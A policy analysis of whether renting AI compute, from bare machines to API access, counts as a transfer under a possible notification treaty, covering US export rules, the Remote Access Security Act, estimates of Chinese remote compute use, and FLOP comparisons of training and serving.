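# Whether inference, fine-tuning and API access count as transfers of AI compute

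## What is rented when AI compute is rented, and what a notice would be for

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly Nvidia designs, which data-centre operators install by the thousand and connect with fast networks. A company can buy these chips or pay the company that runs them, the provider, to use them remotely.

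Renting AI compute is common because data centres are expensive to build, and companies can easily rent it in other countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet until late 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in Japan or Malaysia. If states agreed to notify one another of transfers of AI compute to foreign parties, they would have to specify whether renting counts, and "renting" covers several quite different services.

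### Five services, from most control to least

A customer has the most control when renting a bare machine. The provider hands over whole servers, and the customer installs everything on them, including the operating system. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how providers could help regulators, notes that the provider still runs the network around them. With a virtual machine, the provider also controls the hypervisor, a program that presents a server, or a slice of one, to the customer as a separate computer. The customer still chooses the software inside it. Both arrangements are called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

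On a managed platform, also called platform as a service (PaaS), the customer doesn't handle the machines. It uploads data and either brings its own training code or picks an existing model, and the provider's software finds free chips, starts the job and restarts it after a fault. The customer gives up some control, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on a pending US bill, points out that a company renting bare machines to train a model could also train it on a managed platform.

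Providers also host customers' own models. The customer uploads finished weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the provider runs the model and returns its outputs. Hosting usually falls under PaaS as well. With API access, the customer sends requests to the provider's own model through a programming interface and gets outputs back. This is software as a service (SaaS), which Heim and colleagues exclude from their definition of compute provision.

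| Service | Who holds the weights | Who chooses the workload | What the provider ordinarily sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machine (IaaS) | Customer | Customer | Customer details, type and number of chips, hours of use, power draw, network traffic |
| Virtual machine (IaaS) | Customer | Customer | The same, and often how busy the chips and their memory are |
| Managed training or fine-tuning (PaaS) | Depends on the platform: some let the customer download the new weights, some keep them | Customer, from the jobs the platform supports | Usage records, the kind of job, and the starting model if it comes from the provider's list |
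| Hosting of the customer's model (PaaS) | Customer, with a copy on the provider's machines | Customer picks the model; the service only runs it | Usage records, the size of the model, the number and length of requests |
| API access (SaaS) | Provider | Provider picks the model; customer picks the requests | The requests and outputs, which pass through the provider's own software |

For IaaS, Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. Providers keep billing records of the hardware a customer ordered and the hours it ran, which are harder for the customer to falsify than a name or address. IaaS is typically designed so that providers cannot inspect or retain customers' code, data or training settings. A company renting out bare machines therefore knows how much compute it has supplied but has only indirect signs of what it was used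 for, while a company selling API access knows exactly which model ran because it ran the model itself.

One request can also involve two rentals. OpenAI has run its models on Microsoft's chips, and Anthropic has used Amazon's and Google's. When a foreign customer queries such a model, the model company knows the customer, but the chip owner may see only the model company. A treaty would have to specify which of them gives notice.

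### What the chips do

Customers use AI chips for four main kinds of work. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's weights towards values that would have made its predictions more accurate. This produces a general model. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on an existing model with a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal documents or well-handled customer queries.

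In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, rather than imitating a fixed text. A test or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. In inference, the model answers and its weights don't change.

Heim and colleagues group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "enhancement", and add an earlier design stage in which researchers try out small models. Separating fine-tuning from reinforcement learning is more useful for a notice, because reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference and ordinary fine-tuning involves almost none.

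Engineers measure all this work in FLOP, single additions or multiplications of numbers, and two rules of thumb give the cost per token for a model with N active parameters (parameters being, for this purpose, the weights):

- inference takes about 2N FLOP per token;
- training takes about 6N FLOP per token.

The 2N comes from the forward pass, in which the chips run a token through the model. For each weight, they do one multiplication and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training uses the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass in which the chips work through the layers in reverse to find how each weight contributed to the error. At each layer they do two calculations, each about as large as the forward one, to carry the error back to the previous layer and to work out the correction to the weights. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N, which brings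 the total to about 6N.

"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token has an N of 50 billion. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating one token would take about 10¹¹ FLOP. Both rules leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so they underestimate the compute needed for very long documents.

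The same chips can usually do any of these jobs, so a customer with bare machines can switch between inference and training without asking anyone. A customer may also want capacity for both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the lab wanted capacity mainly for inference but also asked about training clusters.

### What a notification duty does

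A notification duty is a treaty obligation to tell other parties, or an agency, about a specified event. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, but neither gave up the right to launch. Under such a duty for AI compute, the provider's state would report how many chips a foreign customer is getting access to, and the service would go ahead. Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction in domestic regulation between reporting, where a provider passes information to a government, and enforcement, where the provider cuts off a customer.

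The information is worth having partly because other checks depend on it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared uses of large-scale compute are what it says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, which includes accounting for the use of every known data centre. A notice gives inspectors a declaration to test. The declaration could be false or incomplete, and Baker and colleagues think most of the technical tools for catching a determined cheat still need substantial research.

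Remote use matters because a chip's location is a poor guide to who benefits from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent obtained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. If a treaty covered only chip shipments, its register would correctly list those chips under Japan but would not include Tencent. Carnegie also expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Chips age quickly, so a contract of that length may cover most of a chip's useful life, in which case renting it differs from owning it mainly in legal terms.

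As of early December 2026, no treaty in force requires notice of compute transfers, whether by shipment or by rental. Baker and colleagues wrote about AI agreements as something states might one day make. The nearest attempt was a January 2024 proposal by the US Commerce Department that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. The reports would have gone to the US government, not to other governments. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was still urging the department to put a customer-identification rule into effect.

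### How much compute China rents

China is the case with the most evidence, because US export controls give its companies a strong reason to rent. IAPS estimates that remote use of 670,000 H100-equivalents, the amount reports suggest, would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk converts other chips by dividing their peak speed by the H100's, and puts a B200 at about 2.5, so Tencent's 15,000 chips come to about 37,500 H100-equivalents. The unit suits training better than inference. Nvidia's H20 scores badly on it, for example, but ChinaTalk considers that chip arguably better than the H100 at serving models.

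IAPS took the 670,000 figure from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post published in May that gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies had already reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing the chips that went to China or to companies that rent nothing out left about 16 million, removing what the leading US labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million available for anyone to rent. Nobody thinks China rents all of these, and King considers the true number likely to be near 670,000, provided the reports are accurate.

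The "60 percent" is less certain than the 670,000, because it also depends on how much compute China has of its own. The IAPS figures imply a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million: some 460,000 bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China. The last figure assumes that the chips reach their advertised speeds, which they may not. Adding 670,000 to ChinaTalk's base would increase it by about 37 percent. ChinaTalk's own estimate of remote access is higher, at 1.03 million with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would increase its base by about 56 percent. The 60 and 56 percent figures are close largely by accident, since ChinaTalk's estimates of both rented and owned compute are higher. With either base, renting adds roughly a third or more to the compute China owns.

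Chinese companies seem able to use this capacity for large training runs. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are practical, because the data centres are far away and signals take time to travel. But in training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same building, so the developer's distance from them hardly matters.

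All these estimates date from the spring of 2026, and the market has changed since. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, gave figures of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In mid-November, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington could tighten the rules, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). A new US rule aimed at such rentals came the same month. Chip sellers now refuse to supply smaller cloud companies if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The refusals would offset at least some of the increase from the rush, but there is no good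 public figure for the net effect.

The providers could supply most of the answer from their billing records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. The US government was not obviously better informed. In August 2026, one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

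## Deciding what makes a service a transfer

There is little doubt that shipping chips abroad is a transfer. In a rental, only data crosses the border, so a treaty has to define which event requires a notice. If a transfer is an event by which a customer gains the use of AI compute, drafters can read "gains the use" in at least three ways, each covering a different set of services.

### Control, quantity and result

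Under a control test, a service is a transfer if the customer decides what the chips do. Providers would find this test the easiest to apply, because the contract usually shows who has control before any work starts, and nobody has to look at the customer's code. But the test gives odd results for very small and very large customers. Renting one chip to a student for an afternoon would count as a transfer, while letting a large company send billions of requests to someone else's model would not. Control also comes in degrees. A customer that uploads its own training code to a managed platform never handles the machines, but it does write the code they run.

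Under a quantity test, a service is a transfer if the customer benefits from more than a set amount of computation, whoever runs the machines. The drafter must choose between measuring capacity (how many chips are available at once) and volume (how much work they do over a period). A customer with 10,000 chips for a day and a customer with 100 chips for 100 days both use 240,000 chip-hours, but only the 10,000 chips would suit a large training run.

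A provider could apply the volume version to API access by converting tokens into FLOP. Suppose a customer sends and receives a trillion tokens in a year, using a model with 50 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, serving the customer takes about 10²³ FLOP. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so usually only the provider could do this calculation.

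Under a result test, a service is a transfer if the customer ends up with a capability it lacked. This test comes closest to what worries governments, which don't particularly care about chip-hours as such. But a provider applying it would have to know what the customer could do before the contract and predict what the customer will be able to do afterwards. The baseline also shifts whenever someone releases a better model for free. The drafter would also have to say whether the capability must last, because a customer that downloads new weights keeps them when the contract ends, whereas a customer with API access loses the model when the provider closes the account.

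| Service | Control | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare or virtual machine | Yes | Yes, above the threshold | Depends on the work: yes if the customer trains a better model than it had |
| Managed training or fine-tuning | Partly: the customer picks the job, the provider's software runs the machines | Yes, above the threshold | Usually yes, and lasting if the customer can download the weights |
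| Hosting of the customer's model | Partly: the customer picks the model, but the service only runs it | Yes, above the threshold | Doubtful: the customer already had the model, but perhaps not the chips to run it at scale |
| API access | No | Yes, for very heavy users | Yes while access lasts, if the model is better than any the customer could run itself |

The tests differ most on API access, which is never a transfer under the control test but could be one under either of the others. They also differ on hosting. A lab with a good model but too few chips to serve it gains a great deal from a foreign provider, yet on a strict reading of the result test it gains nothing because it already owned the model. That seems wrong for a treaty about compute. The result test is probably more useful for explaining why states want notices than for deciding when a provider should send one.

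### What export law looks for

US export law is older than cloud computing and uses none of these tests. It applies when a controlled item (a product, software or technical information) goes to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, applied this rule to remote computing in three advisory opinions, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

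The 2009 opinion dealt with a customer that uses a provider's computers to produce controlled technical data and then downloads it. BIS concluded that the provider "would not be the 'exporter'" and that the user is responsible for exporting the data. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, but BIS concluded in 2011 that a provider needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' data, because the provider isn't the exporter of that data. In its 2014 opinion, on what is now called SaaS, BIS concluded that a foreign customer that uses a program in the cloud without downloading it has not received an export of the software.

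These opinions cover less than is often assumed. Latham & Watkins point out that each depends on its own facts, that they address providers' duties rather than users', and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. They also predate the first US controls on AI chips, from 2022, by at least eight years. But businesses relied on them. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies have for nearly twenty years built their compliance on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. BIS interprets its own powers the same way, according to IAPS.

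Data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East relied on this reading of the law to build their rental business with Chinese customers, according to another law firm, Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

Export law has one precedent for a transfer in which nothing moves. Since 2016, storing controlled technical data on a foreign server has not counted as an export if the data is unclassified, is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard, and is not deliberately kept in a country under a US arms embargo. The export takes place when the company gives a foreign person the means to read the data, such as a password or decryption key. A notification duty for rented compute would need roughly the same trigger, the grant of access.

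### Rules that singled out training

From 2023, US officials tried to regulate remote use by targeting one activity, the training of large AI models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above a certain speed.

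That threshold is high, at about seventeen times the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the trillion-parameter example in the previous section. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, a cluster the size of the one Tencent rents through a Japanese provider, about 37,500 H100-equivalents, would need about eleven weeks of continuous work to cross it. The provider would have had nothing to report if the same cluster had spent five years only running finished models.

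The department's January 2024 proposal put the order into regulatory language. It covered dealings that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model, so a provider would have had to judge what a customer might do as well as what the customer was doing. It defined IaaS to include any service on which the customer can run software that is not predefined, and expressly included services that the provider partly manages. The test is therefore whether the customer controls what software runs. A managed platform that accepts the customer's own training code meets the definition, but ordinary API access does not, because the customer can only use the program on offer.

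Neither text led to any reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. The customer-identification half of the proposal rested on a separate order from January 2021, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk was still urging the department to adopt that half.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the last week of the Biden administration, took a different approach to controlling training. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS reasoned that developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the best models, and that the weights are the valuable product because a model's design is often public or fairly easy to work out. The rule therefore required licences to send advanced chips to any country and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The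 chip licence applied whether the buyer meant to train models or only to run them, so the rule covered more than its reasoning about training did. However, BIS expected American developers to keep models in data centres abroad to give approved foreign customers good remote service, and it treated this as a benefit to protect.

Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

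BIS still treated training as a special case after the change of government. In 2025, according to Baker McKenzie, it warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. BIS relied on its existing powers over dangerous end uses, so it did not have to change its view of what counts as an export.

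There were decent reasons to start with training. Very large runs are rare, have a beginning and an end, and produce weights that the customer can keep, so a training rule approximates the result test without anyone having to measure capabilities. But the provider has to know that the job is training. On bare machines it has only indirect signs of that, and a customer who wanted to avoid a report could describe the work as something else.

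### A chip licence with conditions on remote users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, also mentions inference. It replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences to export Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. In return, it sets conditions on how the consignee, the company receiving the chips, uses them. The consignee must screen its customers so that prohibited parties, such as military users, cannot get remote access. The applicant must also give BIS a list of the intended IaaS users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or any of five other listed places.

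If the consignee rents out the chips, two more conditions apply. It may not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a prohibited party direct or indirect remote access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". The second condition would cover a military user who only sends requests to a finished model. The rule therefore uses a control test to decide whom the applicant lists, a result test for weights, and something close to an API rule for prohibited parties.

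BIS had the power to impose these conditions because they attach to a licence for physical chips. They don't apply to chips that reached a data centre in Malaysia or Japan without such a licence. The list of remote users is still a useful model for a notification duty, since a government learns who will be using the chips before it lets them ship.

The drafting has gaps that a treaty should avoid. The list covers only IaaS users, so a customer of a managed training platform in the same building might not appear. The rule's explanatory text also requires the facility to limit "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)". "Inference" there could mean only customers running their own models on rented machines, or it could also include customers buying answers from a model the facility runs.

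### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill known as RASA would give BIS power over remote access itself. Its two versions differ greatly in scope, and IAPS has proposed a change to the Senate version.

| | House text | Senate text | Senate text as IAPS would amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Any network connection | IaaS | IaaS and PaaS, including managed AI services |
| Items the customer reaches | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List | Items on the Commerce Control List |
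| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The same |
| What the Commerce Secretary must find | That use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | That use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk | The same |
| Expiry | None | After ten years | The same |

The Commerce Control List sets out the products, software and technology subject to specific controls, including advanced AI chips. US export jurisdiction is much wider. According to Latham & Watkins, it generally covers everything physically in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign products made with American content or technology.

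The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item the bill covers from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition doesn't mention IaaS, PaaS or SaaS. Both IAPS and Baker McKenzie read it as reaching SaaS, and it is hard to read it otherwise, because a Canadian dentist who books patients through a web service in Virginia is a foreign person using an item in the United States over the internet.

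The advantage of such a broad text is that providers cannot escape it by repackaging their services. If the law covered only some services, a company could put a thin layer of management software over its machines and sell the same computing power under another name. A broad text also saves Congress from predicting what providers will sell in ten years. Supporters have mostly argued that the bill is urgent rather than making these drafting points. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), for example, presented the bill as necessary for BIS to enforce its chip controls fully.

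The main objection, which the dentist example illustrates, is that too broad a law could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software, as IAPS warn. Defenders can reply that controls require the Secretary to find a serious risk first, and Baker McKenzie take that requirement as a sign that some SaaS and IaaS would stay free of controls. BIS would also have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence. These are real limits, but officials would be setting them on their own authority, and "could pose" is not a demanding standard.

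The reply is even weaker for a treaty. A statute that grants powers can be broad because someone will write narrower regulations under it. A treaty's notification clause would apply as written unless the parties create a body to narrow it, so copying the House definition into a treaty would require providers to report even customers like the dentist.

Including SaaS could also extend the law from chips to AI models, because a customer sending requests to a model uses both the model and the chips it runs on. IAPS point out that the House text could therefore give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, which goes well beyond closing a gap in chip controls. They don't think this is a reason to leave SaaS out, because Congress could use the bill to spell out what BIS may and may not do about models. The government would then rely less on powers that fit the purpose badly, such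 as the controls on military-intelligence users that it used to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. This is a reasonable argument for a domestic law, but a treaty on compute transfers that covered SaaS would require countries to negotiate over models too.

The Senate text, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), takes its definition of IaaS from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's 2011 definitions sort cloud services by how much the customer controls, so the Senate text sets a strict control test by adopting the one for IaaS.

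Their case rests on treating remote access like a physical export. Senator Dave McCormick's office, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), argued that if the United States can forbid the export of a technology, it should be able to control remote access to it, and gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. The argument is strongest for bare machines, where a renter can do nearly everything an owner can, and it weakens as the provider keeps more control. The narrow scope also means ordinary software companies don't have to wonder whether the law applies to them.

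The Senate text, however, covers more workloads than the earlier training rules. It gives three examples of dangerous use: training a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control; accessing tools for offensive cyber operations; and surveillance meant to undermine human rights. A surveillance agency would mostly run finished models, so renting chips for inference can fall within the bill.

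The limits on customers contain a smaller gap. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese because the text classifies customers by their ultimate parent, but the definition covers only access from outside the United States. Engineers in the same company's California office could apparently log in to a cluster in Virginia without triggering the definition, although the House text would cover their access.

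IAPS considers the Senate's choice of services too narrow because it leaves out training on managed platforms. IAPS's amendment would add platform as a service (PaaS), including machine-learning services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". It would keep the restriction to items on the Commerce Control List.

The four verbs cover most of what a customer might want from rented AI chips. "Develop", "train" and "fine-tune" cover managed training. They would also cover fine-tuning services that keep the new weights with the provider, because the wording doesn't require the customer to receive them. "Operate" covers hosting a customer's own model. It is less clear whether it applies when a customer picks an openly available model from a provider's menu and pays by the token, because the customer chooses the model and the provider runs it,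 so either could be said to operate it. If sending requests were enough to count as operating a model, the word would also cover API access, which IAPS treat as a separate question.

Because IAPS's draft amendment introduces the verbs with "including", they serve as examples of PaaS and do not narrow it. NIST's PaaS covers platforms for any kind of application, so a platform that hosts a shop's website also counts as a cloud infrastructure service. This does little harm in the bill, because the customer must also be accessing a controlled item such as an advanced AI chip. A treaty without an equivalent of the Commerce Control List would do better to use the verbs as a limit, covering managed platforms only where they let a customer perform one of the listed actions on an AI model.

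None of these texts had become law by the summer of 2026. An earlier House bill, which covered only items on the Commerce Control List, passed in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The current one passed the House on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has the Senate version. At the end of July, Freshfields wrote that the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote and had a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. By late November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls Is So Important*, Republicans were joining Democrats in promising tighter chip controls, perhaps with enough votes to override a veto. It is not certain that RASA would be the bill they used.

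Two China hawks in the House, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, have proposed something closer to a notice. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), their Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Because reporting would be voluntary and depend on suspicion, a large rental that looked ordinary would go unreported. BIS acted without waiting for Congress, and its November 2026 rule on remote access uses the bureau's existing power over the chips that data centres buy.

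## Comparing what the same rented chips yield in training and in serving

A reporting rule that covers only training, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, makes sense if a foreign customer gains less strategic capability from serving a model (running it to answer requests) than from pretraining one. Strategic capability here means whatever a state could turn into military, economic or technological advantage. Serving probably does yield less than pretraining for very large rentals, but it can easily yield more for small ones.

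### What the customer keeps

A customer that rents chips to pretrain a model keeps the weights when the rental ends. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The customer can run the model on any suitable chips for years, adapt it and pass copies to others, including an army. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training in case of a fault, so a customer whose account is closed on day 60 of a 90-day run still has a model, though a weaker one than it planned.

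Serving requires an existing model and gives the customer only outputs, such as answers, documents and code. If the provider cuts access, new outputs stop at once. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy users of inference may have to go to cloud providers, which would give governments some leverage over them. But a customer that holds the weights can move to another provider, and for a small model it may not need one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that free tools already let consumer hardware run compressed versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

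Model weights are most useful to a country that has chips to run them on. China has more than a million H100-equivalents of its own, so a Chinese lab could rent chips abroad for the training run and then serve the model at home, where no foreign provider could switch it off.

### Why training needs tighter links

Renting chips for large pretraining runs is also harder, because the chips have to work as one machine. Developers usually put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips, and each group processes its own share of a batch of text. Before the next batch starts, the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights, with one number for every weight.

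Suppose 1,000 H100s are training a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, in batches of 4 million tokens. At a realistic speed, each batch takes about six seconds. Each group therefore has to send at least 200 gigabytes of corrections every six seconds, or more than 30 gigabytes per second.

Serving the same model takes far less communication than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the whole model with plenty of room left. The chips inside each server need fast links to one another, but the servers don't need to exchange anything. Only text has to leave the building. If the 1,000 chips together produced half a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, they would send out about 2 megabytes per second. A single group in the training run sends more than 15,000 times as much.

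Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could use this difference. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and an outside connection that can carry text but is too slow for training corrections. They think engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing technology.

The difference also affects how visible a customer is. A company serving a model can spread its order over dozens of providers in several countries, each of which would see only a modest rental. Pretraining a large model normally requires one big contract, which is much easier to notice.

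Both halves of this contrast have exceptions. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, particularly if a state were trying to hide it. In serving, the largest models run more efficiently when developers spread them over many closely linked chips, which is one reason the research institute Epoch AI built a new index of serving capacity that counts memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that serving can improve much more than raw speed does.

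### Ninety days of training on 1,000 chips

An H100-class chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so 1,000 of them can do 9.89 × 10¹⁷. Chips never reach their peak for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that they do achieve, and 40 percent is a common assumption for training. The forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI*, for instance, uses 40 percent and a three-month run to guess at the size of the latest frontier models. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

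9.89 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At six operations per parameter per token, this is enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 5 trillion tokens.

According to Epoch AI, Alibaba used about this much compute for Qwen-2, which it released in 2024. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 160 times as much. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall in between. They took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

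| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (2024) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 88 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | up to 8 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years |

According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The 1,000 chips would need 20 months to do one such run.

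Most of these figures are estimates, and the top of the range is especially uncertain because labs disclose so little. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post from before Anthropic's statement, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That could still be right, since the statement covers only "most" models. Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller total to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into the stages after pretraining.

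Even under more generous assumptions, the 1,000-chip customer gets less compute than GPT-4's training took. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, a six-month rental doubles the time, and 50 percent utilization raises the total by another quarter. Together, these changes give about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Better algorithms might help more. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a customer that spent 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP well in 2026 would get a much better model than Qwen-2.

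backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes Anthropic's figure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and adds that it includes the training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A lab would then still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, or eight years on the 1,000 chips. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 before a 90-day rental of this size produced such a model. The customer would also need to know the newer methods, which labs mostly keep secret.

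### The same chips serving a model

Now suppose the customer already has a model with 100 billion active parameters and uses the chips to run it. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. At 10 percent utilization, the cluster produces:

- 9.89 × 10¹⁷ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 490,000 tokens per second;
- 490,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 43 billion tokens per day.

An AI agent is a model working through a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The cluster could run nearly 10,000 agents at once, each generating 50 tokens per second, which is several times faster than people read.

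Over 90 days of serving, the cluster would process about 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion in the training run. The totals are close because training takes three times as much work per token but uses four times as much of the chips' capacity. So the customers get similar numbers of tokens processed, and the difference between them is the form in which they receive the results.

Utilization is lower in serving because the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. To produce a token, they read the model's weights from memory, and for a single user they do only two operations with each two-byte weight. An H100 can do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a single user would leave it idle more than 99 percent of the time. Providers therefore serve many users together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. As Tom's Hardware's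 *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency and TCO* explains, this gets the most out of each chip. It also makes each user wait longer, so utilization depends partly on how fast the customer wants answers.

The number of agents is proportional to utilization and inversely proportional to the number of active parameters. The largest model in this table has 450 billion active parameters, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series.

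| Active parameters | 5 percent utilization | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 9,900 agents | 19,800 | 59,300 |
| 100 billion | 4,900 | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| 450 billion | 1,100 | 2,200 | 6,600 |

Nesov assumes that commercial providers reach 30 or 40 percent utilization of either the chips' memory bandwidth or their arithmetic capacity, so 10 percent may be too cautious. In training, model size doesn't change the total FLOP, only how many tokens the customer can train on.

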